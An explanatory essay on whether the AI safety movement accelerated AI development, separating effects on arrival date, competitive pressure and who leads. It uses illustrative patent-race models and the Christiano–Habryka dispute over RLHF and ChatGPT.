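# How the AI safety movement may have changed AI development: the date, the competitive pressure and who leads

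## What it means to say the safety movement accelerated AI

The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, funders, writers and company founders who have tried to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. Some of them also helped start, fund and staff the companies that now build the most capable AI systems. Critics, many of them from inside the movement, say that by doing so it accelerated the technology it feared.

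The case usually rests on a handful of events. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who fears that AI could end humanity, was an early investor. In 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists among the safety field's new organisations. Over the following years safety researchers at both companies developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2021 Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which promised more caution than its rivals and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, took early investment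 from the safety movement. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Timelines Wiki dates an AI "arms race" from that release.

People who say the safety movement accelerated AI are making different complaints, about rivalry, speed or who holds power. An article in Salon (2024) complains of rivalry, accusing Tallinn of "sparking and fueling the AGI race". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers about the movement's mistakes, found no consensus, but a recurring theme was that support for the leading AGI companies had produced race dynamics. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives the fullest recent version of the charge in *What just happened?* (2026). He complains there about speed, calling the launch of ChatGPT "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI" because it drew in billions of dollars. In a companion post, *Did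 the alignment community underestimate its power*, his concern is who holds power, and he warns that the movement trusts Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI. Ngo is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he objects that people said they were doing one thing and did another.

The movement's political opponents make nearly the reverse accusation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, super PACs (American campaign funds with no spending limit) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse the "doomers" of impeding American progress and promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic. Both accusations can be true, because the movement's money could have sped AI up in 2015 and a bill could slow it down in 2026.

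### Three questions

The safety movement may have changed when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An action's date effect is how far it moves that arrival date, and in which direction. For example, an investment that moves arrival from June 2035 to March 2035 has a date effect of three months earlier.

The pressure effect is how much an action changes the competitive pressure on developers to choose speed over caution. A company responds to this pressure when it cuts a six-week safety test to two weeks because a competitor is about to launch. The shorter test may or may not help the company reach transformative AI sooner.

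The leader effect is the change an action makes in who is in front when companies build the dangerous systems. The candidates are the frontier developers, the companies whose best models are at or near the most capable in existence. The front-runner's lead is the time the next developer needs to reach the front-runner's present capability. If the runner-up could match today's best model in four months, the lead is four months. The leader effect concerns only who holds the lead, not how long it is, though a short lead tends to raise the competitive pressure whoever holds it.

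Any one of these can change without the others changing. Suppose two bakers want to open the first bakery in a small town, and the landlord of the only suitable shop will give one of them the keys on 1 June. If he picks the baker who scrubs her ovens over the one who doesn't, that changes who leads, but the town still gets its first bakery on the same day, and neither baker has worked faster or skipped more steps than before.

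Cases in AI are seldom this clean, because the date, the competitive pressure and who leads affect one another. Fear of a rival makes developers hurry, which brings the date forward. A careful developer with a long lead may stop and test for six months, so who leads can also change the date. Each of the three effects still needs its own evidence.

### Compared with what?

Answering each question requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if nobody had taken the action. We can't work out the date effect of founding Anthropic just from the company's existence and the fast progress in AI since 2021. We also need to know what its founders, investors and customers would have done instead.

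Whether the safety movement accelerated AI depends on how much of the movement one imagines removing from history. Suppose three safety-minded teams could each have released a popular chatbot in 2022, and nobody else could have done so before 2024. If any one team had not existed, the public would still have had a chatbot in 2022, so each team can truthfully say it did not change the date. If none of the three had existed, the public would have waited until at least 2024. Ngo makes roughly this complaint about ChatGPT. He guesses that its makers told themselves somebody else would do it if they didn't, and he points out that the most likely alternative was another group of researchers who also called their motive safety and had the same excuse. Critics of the movement tend to consider all such teams together, while defenders tend to consider one, so both can be right on the same facts.

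*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is a short piece of speculative fiction set in a world without the safety movement, and so without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories carry on the research. Investment grows slowly, and in 2025 language models come into use as dull back-office infrastructure, with no budget for safeguards. Then companies notice that bigger models work better, at a time when good chips are plentiful. After 2027, progress has mostly caught up with the fastest real-world forecasts, and the ending is more explosive, with very little safety work behind it. The author grants that the safety-minded firms accelerated progress, "but that's not all they did", and also that a story is not evidence. The story depends on the premise that somebody would soon have noticed that scale works. One could just as easily write a version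 in which, without OpenAI, large language models stay unfashionable for a decade. The story does show that the movement could have changed the timing of AI a lot in the middle years and very little by the end, while still making the companies and their habits quite different.

### Where the separation comes from

The literature on slowing AI down had to make these distinctions first. In December 2022 Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the safety movement had dismissed deliberate slowing without much thought. To head off misunderstanding she said what she would count as slowing:

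- lowering the speed of AI progress in general, as would happen if funding fell;
- moving effort away from work that leads more directly to risky outcomes and into other work;
- halting a category of work until people can be strongly confident that it is safe.

Reversing each item on her list gives several meanings of "accelerated", even leaving rivalry aside. A donor can speed up the whole field, or a research group can draw talent from a safer line of work into a riskier one. People often disagree about which line is riskier. According to Ngo, some people at DeepMind thought language models were a safer route to AGI than agents that learn by trial and error, so they saw faster progress on language models as a benefit.

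Everything on Grace's list concerns how soon something arrives. She discusses competition and leadership as objections to slowing AI. One objection, which she takes from the writer Scott Alexander, is that if the safety movement tries to slow AI, it will mostly slow the United States and the friendlier, more careful companies, and the reckless ones will get there first. Anyone who argues this way accepts that the plan would move the date in the right direction but rejects it because of who would then lead.

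In 2023 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had led a survey of machine-learning researchers the year before, analyzed the idea in more detail. He wrote that slowing AI "is not monolithic" and that the side effects of trying to slow it sometimes matter more than the slowing. He listed 22 variables that such an attempt might change. The table groups those most directly related to the three effects, though he did not group them this way himself.

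| Variable | Stein-Perlman's view of it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace of progress | Later arrival lowers risk, other things equal | Date |
| Time near dangerous systems | Worth more than the same time earlier | Date |
| Room to scale up computing power quickly | Bad, since progress could then come in a burst | Date |
| Number of close rivals, and the gaps between them | More rivals and smaller gaps are bad | Pressure |
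| Ability of developers to coordinate | Lets them slow together when none would slow alone | Pressure |
| Relative speed of safer developers | Slowing them more than the others is bad | Leader |
| Who influences AI, and how well they would use it | Better if wiser and better-informed actors do | Leader |
| Relation between the West and China | Affects both the incentive to race and who is ahead | Pressure and leader |

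Several other entries describe the benefits and harms of a later date. A later date would allow more safety research and give governments more time to act. It would also lengthen the period in which people can misuse weaker AI, or great powers can go to war, before powerful AI is there to help. These entries concern the value of a date effect. A few entries, such as which technical route leads to advanced AI, fit none of the three effects well.

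"Time near dangerous systems" needs its own line because an action can delay dangerous AI and still shorten the period just before it arrives, which matters most. Stein-Perlman imagines a company that would by default use ten times more computing power for training each year, and a rule that limits it to doubling. After three years, the company is using 8 times its original amount instead of 1,000 times. If the rule then lapses, the company has a strong incentive to catch up quickly. This unused room for fast progress is called an overhang. Dangerous AI arrives later than it would have without the rule, but the period just before it is shorter.

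That final approach is also when a developer has to accept the alignment tax, the extra time, money or lost performance needed to make a system safe. Stein-Perlman expects a developer with more time near the end to be more able and more willing to accept it. Competition makes the same tax harder to accept, because rivals may overtake a company that spends three months on safety. Some companies would also accept the tax more readily than others in the same position.

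His verdicts on three cases show why he separates the date from competitive pressure and who leads. The date moves later in all three, but he approves of only one. He rates it "great" if all dangerous AI could magically be slowed uniformly. He rates it "bad" if one careful company at the front slows down alone, because the date moves a little later and the company loses its place to developers who care less. He also rates an immediate, short American moratorium "bad", because progress would run faster after it ended and more companies, some of them less careful, would be near the front.

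Those verdicts rely on Stein-Perlman's 2023 judgement that the leading companies at the time (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic) were luckily safety-conscious. A reader who doubts this can use the same variables and reach the opposite verdict on the lone company. Some of his readers also objected that he had left out politics, since a leading company that shut itself down for safety might change what governments are willing to do.

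### One company, three answers

In March 2025 Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, came closest to asking all three questions together, though only about Anthropic. In *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* he answers that it does, "at least a little", but not by much, because other companies are racing anyway. He finds it more plausible that Anthropic makes matters worse "as opposed to 'shorter'", because so few companies aim openly at AGI that one more makes the goal look real and leaves other companies and countries afraid of missing out. He is most sceptical that Anthropic could get a lead over more dangerous companies, because everyone else is moving so fast.

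So a single company is judged to have a small effect on the date, a larger effect on competitive pressure and a doubtful effect on who leads. Even Raemon mixes these categories when he includes, under the date, his worry that Anthropic pushes OpenAI to release products with less testing, which is a matter of pressure. He also thinks that Anthropic's founding and Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI probably did shorten timelines significantly. Starting the company and keeping it going have separate effects on the date, so an estimate of one does not apply to the other.

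Other recent work separates two of the three at a time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper on the site of the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, presents an economic model in which firms trade speed against safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. The effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, changes direction at a critical market size, beyond which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This result comes from a model rather than measurements of real companies, but within the model one cannot infer the change in risk from the change in date.

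The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, treats the two as separate choices in practice. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its July plan, whose six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They want to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 and to spread power across more companies and countries. Stein-Perlman had counted additional rivals near the front of AI development as a danger. Setting the date at 2040 does not settle whether many developers under a shared slowdown would put as much competitive pressure on each other as a few do without one.

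## A model that keeps the three effects apart

Economists have a simple model of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole reward. With small changes, the model puts a number on each of the three effects. If the firms are AI labs and the invention is transformative AI, it can show how the date, the competitive pressure and the likely leader change when a safety-minded lab joins the race. All the rates and risks in cases A, B and C below are illustrative round figures, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and are not estimates.

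### How a patent race works

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for a research programme and then wait for a success that comes at random. Spending more raises a firm's success rate, which economists often write as λ (lambda), but doesn't guarantee an early success. A lab with a rate of 0.05 a year has about a 5% chance of succeeding in any one year, however long it has already been trying. Working alone, it would wait an average of 1/0.05 = 20 years.

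When several labs race, their rates add up. Three labs at 0.05 a year have a combined rate of 0.15, so the expected wait for the first success is 1/0.15, or 6.67 years. Each lab's chance of being the first is its own rate divided by the combined rate, which here is one in three. In symbols, if lab i has the rate λᵢ and Σλ is the sum of all the rates:

- expected wait for the first success = 1/Σλ
- chance that lab i arrives first = λᵢ/Σλ

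Both formulas need each lab's luck to be independent of the others' luck.

In Loury's formula, the chance that a particular firm has won by a particular date is the firm's share of the combined rate multiplied by the chance that any firm has succeeded by that date. The share doesn't depend on the date, so knowing only that the race ended in year three doesn't help you guess who won. That is why the model suits this question. An action can change the combined rate, and so the date, without changing the existing labs' odds against one another. It can also change who is likely to win without changing the combined rate.

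### Adding the risk

In a patent race it doesn't matter to the public which firm wins. For AI, the risk of catastrophe has to depend on who arrives first, on when they arrive and on how hard the labs are competing. Suppose the risk is 30% if an ordinary lab arrives first after the 6.67 years that three labs would take on average. If a careful lab arrives first at the same date, the risk is 15%. Each year lost adds 1.5 percentage points, whoever wins. Competitive pressure adds some further number of points, which can stay blank for the moment, because the model can show how large it would have to be to change the verdict. The whole calculation is then:

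change in risk = (1.5 × years lost) − (15 × chance that the careful lab arrives first) + pressure

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models when competing firms would slow down without a government making them, gives one reason to let risk depend on the date. In its model, safety (something like the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions) advances at a fixed pace however fast the firms go. A disaster becomes possible once the most advanced firm gets ahead of safety, and a bigger gap never makes it less likely. A field that takes longer to reach the same capability therefore has more safety in place when it gets there. The 1.5 points a year are only a placeholder for how much this lowers the risk. Someone who thinks safety researchers can do little until nearly dangerous systems exist would use a smaller figure for the early years.

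### Case A: a careful lab joins

A careful lab with a rate of 0.05 a year joins three ordinary labs at 0.05 each. Its founders bring new money and new people, so the other labs don't slow down. The combined rate rises from 0.15 to 0.20, and the expected wait falls from 6.67 years to 5. Losing 1.67 years adds 2.5 points of risk, which is the date effect expressed as risk. The careful lab has a 25% chance of arriving first, and the risk is 15 points lower if it does, so the leader effect is a quarter of −15, or −3.75 points.

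Together these come to −1.25 points, so the new lab reduces the risk unless it adds more than 1.25 points through competitive pressure. That margin is small. If the pressure affected only the three ordinary labs, which still win three races out of four, the new lab would do net harm once it raised their risk by about 1.7 points.

Looking only at the cases where the careful lab arrives first gives the same answer, because its research doesn't change the outcome otherwise. It arrives first in a quarter of cases. The other three labs are then still 6.67 years away on average, because past failures don't bring success any closer in this kind of race. The world therefore loses 6.67 years, which makes the outcome 10 points worse, but gets a careful leader, which makes it 15 points better. A larger careful lab would arrive first more often, but these two amounts would stay the same.

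The trade does depend on how long the other labs would have taken without the newcomer. If they were two years away, the newcomer's victory would lose 3 points through lost time and still save 15. If they were ten years away, it would also lose 15, which would cancel the whole benefit. People who defend a safety-minded lab by saying that others would soon have done the same thing disagree about this number with critics who reply that nobody else was close. On these figures, joining a crowded race near its end is much easier to justify than starting one, although a year lost near the end may count for more than 1.5 points.

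Pressure might not rise, either. In the model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more firms make the race riskier. But UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a plain account of that research, describes an exception. If a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In that case the pressure effect of the new lab could be negative, and all the labs might be better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a promise that rivals don't believe gives them no reason to slow down.

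*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the economists behind that model, reached a different result about the number of competitors. It studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. If that applied to AI labs, going from one lab to two would be dangerous, but going from three to four would lower the pressure. The most reckless player also determines whether a given level of activity can last, so a newcomer's caution alone wouldn't calm the others.

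*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms. When the danger is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. A careful, well-intentioned lab that joins such a race and keeps going therefore gives its rival a reason to keep going too.

### Case B: a careful lab splits off

Now suppose the careful lab takes its people and money from an existing lab. Half of one ordinary lab leaves to form the careful lab, and each half has a rate of 0.025 a year. The combined rate is still 0.15 and the expected wait is still 6.67 years, so the date effect is zero. The careful lab arrives first with a probability of 0.025/0.15, or one in six, which makes the leader effect −2.5 points. The split therefore reduces the risk unless pressure adds more than 2.5 points. That limit is twice the one in case A, although the careful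 lab is half the size.

A real company probably falls somewhere between the two cases. Some of its engineers would otherwise have worked for a rival, and some of its funding would otherwise have gone to property or medicine. Suppose a careful lab has a rate of 0.05, and half of that is taken from the ordinary labs. The combined rate then rises only to 0.175. The table compares this mixed case with the other two.

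| | Case A: all new | Mixed: half new | Case B: a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful lab's rate per year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Expected wait, in years | 5.00 | 5.71 | 6.67 |
| Chance that the careful lab arrives first | 25% | 28.6% | 16.7% |
| Date effect, in points of risk | +2.5 | +1.4 | 0 |
| Leader effect, in points of risk | −3.75 | −4.3 | −2.5 |
| Pressure that would cancel the benefit | 1.25 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

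If the careful lab takes half its resources from rivals, the pressure it can cause before it does harm more than doubles, because the world loses less time and the lab's competitors are weaker. To get the same margin with entirely new resources, the lab would have to be about 21 points safer than an ordinary lab instead of 15. So judging a new lab requires knowing where its staff and money came from as well as how careful it is.

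The zero in case B holds only if the split doesn't change how anyone behaves. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, which raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. The split would then bring the date forward even with no extra investment.

### Case C: pressure changes the careful lab

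Cases A and B treat pressure as a separate amount to add at the end. But competition may also make a careful lab less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If the company cuts some of that testing to protect its market share, there is less benefit in having it lead.

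In case A, competition could also weaken the careful lab's precautions and raise its risk from 15% to 25%, while the ordinary labs stay at 30%. The careful lab's advantage would then shrink from 15 points to 5, and the leader effect would shrink from −3.75 points to −1.25. The date effect would still be +2.5 points, so the careful lab's arrival would raise the risk by 1.25 points overall, even though the ordinary labs are as careful as before.

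It is less clear how much of the change to attribute to pressure, because the answer depends on the order in which the effects are added. With three ordinary labs, the risk is 30%. If the careful lab is added first, with its precautions intact and a one-in-four chance of leading, the risk falls by 3.75 points. Adding the pressure then raises the risk by 2.5 points overall, because it raises the careful lab's own risk by 10 points and that lab leads in a quarter of cases. If the pressure is added first, it has no effect, because there is no careful lab in the lead whose precautions it could weaken. Adding the careful lab, with its precautions already weakened, then lowers the risk by only 1.25 points.

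| Order of counting | Date effect | Leader effect | Pressure effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader before pressure | +2.5 | −3.75 | +2.5 | +1.25 |
| Pressure before leader | +2.5 | −1.25 | 0 | +1.25 |

Both orders are valid. The lost precautions matter only when the careful lab leads, so those 2.5 points are a joint effect of pressure and leadership. Averaging the two orders gives −2.5 points for the leader and +1.25 for pressure, but the average is only a convention for dividing the joint effect. A defender of the lab can truthfully quote −3.75 points as the benefit of a careful leader and a critic can truthfully quote −1.25, but they have to agree on the total because it is the same in any order.

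The problem is much bigger when two causes strengthen each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares three racing labs with the same labs under a common rule on research. He traces the extra risk from racing to two causes, the commercial prize for arriving early and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. The contest for the prize explains about 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability if he removes it first and about 39% if he removes it second, with an average of about 65%. Whether the contest causes most of the extra risk therefore depends on the order, which should be reported with any of these percentages.

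### What the model leaves out

The model probably overstates how much a new lab like the one in case A would bring the date forward, partly because it leaves out diminishing returns. In case A the fourth lab adds a third to the field's effort and a third to its speed, but speed seldom rises in proportion to effort. In Gan's model a lab needs four times the computing power to double its pace at a given level of capability. If a lab in that model halves the share of its computing power that goes to research, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Simple proportion would give 36 months. The delay is smaller partly because the lab's supply of chips keeps growing.

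If the same square-root rule held for the field as a whole, the fourth lab would cut the expected wait from 6.67 years to 5.77 instead of 5. The date effect would be about +1.3 points, roughly half the original figure, and the careful lab could add up to 2.4 points through pressure before it did net harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to case B. If returns diminish inside each lab, two half-sized labs together get more done than one whole lab, so the split would bring the date forward by nearly ten months. Whether a large lab wastes effort that two smaller ones would use well depends on how research organisations work, and we can't determine that from the patent race.

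The model also gives each lab its own die, but real labs read the same papers, hire from the same universities and wait for the same chips. If half of the 6.67 years is spent waiting for a better chip or an academic discovery that no lab can hurry, the fourth lab shortens only the other half, from 3.33 years to 2.5, and the date effect falls to +1.25 points. Similarity between labs may also raise the pressure. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that firms are more likely to race to deploy their systems too early as their technologies become more alike. So if the labs have a lot in common, case A probably overstates the effect of the date and understates the effect of pressure.

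It is harder to tell whether spillovers, the benefits that one lab's discoveries bring to others, make the date effect larger or smaller. When a new lab's findings leak to its rivals, the rivals speed up too. The model leaves out this speedup, which would make the date effect larger. But a company that expects to learn from others has less reason to take the first step itself. Choi and colleagues also found that firms may delay entering a market to benefit from their rivals' experiments. In that case, part of what a new lab contributes replaces work that somebody else would have done. Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead of the others, so there is no leader effect.

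Case A also assumes that the ordinary labs carry on as before when the fourth one arrives. In Loury's full model, firms choose how much to invest, and each invests less when it has more rivals because its chance of winning the prize is smaller. The first success still comes earlier with more rivals, but by less than it would if no firm cut back. If all four labs in case A ran at 0.045 instead of 0.05, the expected wait would be 5.56 years and the date effect +1.7 points.

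A small change in when firms pay reverses this result. In *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), firms pay for their research as the race goes on and stop when somebody wins. A firm with more rivals then invests more. Extra rivals shorten the race, so a higher rate of spending won't last as long, and waiting for a later success becomes less attractive. If all four labs ran at 0.055 a year, the expected wait would be 4.55 years and the date effect +3.2 points. AI labs pay in both ways, since they build data centres in advance and pay salaries as they go, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether a new rival makes the existing labs invest more or less.

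The last thing missing is a leader. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in races like Loury's, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead before one of them wins. They then modelled races in which experience improves a firm's chances. In the most extreme one, two firms can't both make a profit by staying in to the end, and the follower can never overtake the leader, so even a tiny head start makes the follower give up at once.

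They found more competition when research comes in stages, because a follower can finish the first stage early by luck and jump ahead of a more experienced rival. In such races firms may compete hard while they are nearly even, and the others may drop out once one gets far enough ahead. A careful lab that starts several years after its rivals would usually have less than the 25% chance of arriving first used in case A, unless the technology changes in ways that let newcomers jump ahead. If both its chance and the amount it brought the date forward were halved, the pressure needed to cancel the benefit would fall from 1.25 points to about 0.6.

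### How one effect changes another

In a real race the three effects also change one another:

- Rivalry speeds research when firms respond as Lee and Wilde describe, so more pressure can bring the date forward.
- A nearer prize sharpens rivalry, because in the races of Fudenberg and colleagues another month of research is worth more to a firm as its experience grows and success becomes more likely.
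- A change in who is ahead changes who is tempted to cut corners, as in the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option.
- A wide gap can ease the pressure and a narrow one can raise it, since in the model of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may neglect safety to win.
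- Delay lets followers catch up when only the leader slows down, as in Stein-Perlman's case of the careful company that slows alone.

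## How safety-motivated work can bring the date forward, and by how much

In case A, a new lab brought transformative AI 20 months closer, but that figure depends on a success rate chosen because it was a convenient round number. In practice, people who worry about AI can bring transformative AI closer by funding AI companies, working for them, inventing techniques, or building products that show investors what AI can do. Each of these brings the date forward only if the same thing would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

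### Money

Suppose a donor who worries about AI gives a young AI company $50 million. If the donor would otherwise have spent it on malaria nets, and nobody else would have given it, the field has $50 million more. If another investor would have given the same amount a year later, the field only gets the money a year earlier. If the donor would otherwise have backed a rival AI company, the field has no extra money, as in case B.

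Much of the money spent at the frontier goes on computing power, which seems to explain most of the progress there. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of each score came from computing power, from methods that the whole field shares and from the company that made the model. Computing power explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Shared methods made computing power 7.5 times as effective over the period, while the amount of computing power used to build the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

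The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high. The comparison starts from one of Meta's Llama models, even though OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in the same period. If it started from GPT-4, better methods would probably account for a larger share of the improvement.

If computing power matters this much, the safety movement's own donations can't have directly brought the date forward much, because they are tiny compared with what companies now spend on chips. They could have had a larger indirect effect, since a few million dollars in a company's first year may determine whether it survives to raise billions. How much this brought the date forward depends on whether those billions would have gone into AI anyway.

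### Skilled people

Paul Christiano, who led the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and did much of the early work on RLHF, has estimated how much his work brought the date forward. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he made a "wild" guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people accelerating AI the most, though not in the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but only if the time gained neither shrinks as others catch up nor grows before powerful AI arrives.

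Christiano expects safety researchers in general to have a small effect on the date, because there are few of them, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and an extra person adds less when many others are already at work. Their effect also depends on whether they would have worked on AI anyway. An engineer who leaves Google for OpenAI because of its safety mission doesn't add anyone to the field, but a physicist who moves into AI and would otherwise have stayed in physics does. Christiano thinks critics have a better case against the safety-minded people who helped to train large language models than against the work on RLHF.

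How much an extra researcher can do depends partly on chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, so a shortage of computing power may slow them down. In the main model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further and assume that progress in algorithms is limited only by computing power for experiments, so extra researchers have no effect on the date unless they bring chips or the money to buy them. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity, and in an appendix they let the number of researchers matter too.

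### Technical ideas

To measure what better ideas contribute, researchers have to separate their effect from that of computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first compares models of different sizes that share a training recipe, which shows how much extra computing power helps. If later models do better than expected from their computing power, the paper counts the difference as algorithmic progress.

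Most single ideas seem to contribute little to AI progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Extrapolating to large models, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One is the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is Chinchilla scaling, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

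Google researchers developed the transformer in work unrelated to safety. DeepMind discovered Chinchilla scaling, which corrected a rule that OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, had published in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient. The computing power used to train notable models was growing 4.1-fold a year, so the gain was equivalent to about 11 months of that growth.

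Its effect on the date of transformative AI may differ from those 11 months. If another lab would have found the same balance two years later, and transformative AI arrives after that, the field has the discovery by then either way. The date then moves only because of what the better models led to during those two years, such as more customers, more investment and an earlier start on the next idea.

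RLHF probably affects the date mostly by making models do what people want, which makes them easier to sell. In Patel's 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said that some degree of alignment makes AI much more usable, and that if alignment were bad enough, people wouldn't build AI systems. The size of RLHF's effect on the date therefore depends on how much money it helped to attract, and in early 2023 people's estimates of that amount differed by billions of dollars.

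### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He thought of testing it with feedback generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. That project went surprisingly well, but a mid-2017 prototype with language models did not, and Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford didn't scale it up. Another colleague, Geoffrey Irving, started a larger language-model team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and its follow-up paper made the method look ready for use in products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He says he wanted to get the simple method working so that researchers could study how it fails and move on to better ones.

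He published his defence of this work in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important to AI companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this. RLHF was almost the only difference he could see between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that the only other capabilities lab to set up its own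 RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and had made it easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He expected a chatbot trained only on examples of good dialogue would have caused much the same sensation. He could accept that releasing ChatGPT was a destructive decision, but he thought it unreasonable to say the release caused $10 billion of investment that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

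OpenAI released a model trained to imitate highly rated answers and then a successor trained with RLHF, which gave some evidence about the effect of RLHF itself. People who had used both disagreed about how much RLHF helped. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, saw a big improvement when imitation training arrived and a much less clear one with RLHF. Another got poor results from the imitation model in small Turing tests, and found ChatGPT better at dialogue within hours of its release. OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so comparing them couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

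Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, soon became known for aggressive behaviour. Habryka accepted another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its failure as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. One commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Someone else suggested that RLHF improves good answers only a little but prevents many bad ones, which may be what a company cares about when it decides whether to launch. If so, comparisons of average quality would understate RLHF's effect on the date.

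The two also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano was sure that Schulman would have turned to language models and done RLHF, or something equally good, without the safety team's earlier work. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an example of somebody else who would have done the work, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have avoided RLHF if people had warned him that it would speed up commercial AI.

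### From dollars to weeks

When Christiano asked how much investment in AI there was altogether, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion in 2023, including start-ups and spending inside companies like Google and Microsoft. Christiano hadn't realised Habryka was counting so broadly, and said he could probably agree to a $10 billion increase on that total, or about 2–5%. Christiano guessed that this would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than one week if the increase lasted only a year.

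He gave no calculation, but a simple one comes out close to his answer. If the computing power used to train AI grows 4.1-fold a year, it grows by about 0.4% a day. A permanent 5% increase therefore puts the field where it would otherwise have been 13 days later, and a 2% increase gains 5 days. In symbols, if investment rises by a fraction x and computing power multiplies by G every year:

- days gained = 365 × ln(1 + x) / ln(G)

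The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumption | 2% more investment | 5% more investment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve in step with it | 5 days | 13 days |
| As above, but algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year whatever anyone spends | 3 days | 7 days |
| Computing power grows only 2-fold a year and algorithms improve in step with it | 10 days | 26 days |
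| As in the top row, but each new dollar counts for 3 (left) or 5 (right) ordinary ones | 15 days | 58 days |

The top row follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where algorithms improve in proportion to computing power. The 3.5-fold figure is their estimate of how fast algorithms improve. If algorithms improve at that rate regardless of spending, the field moves faster, so a 5% head start in computing power brings the date forward by fewer days.

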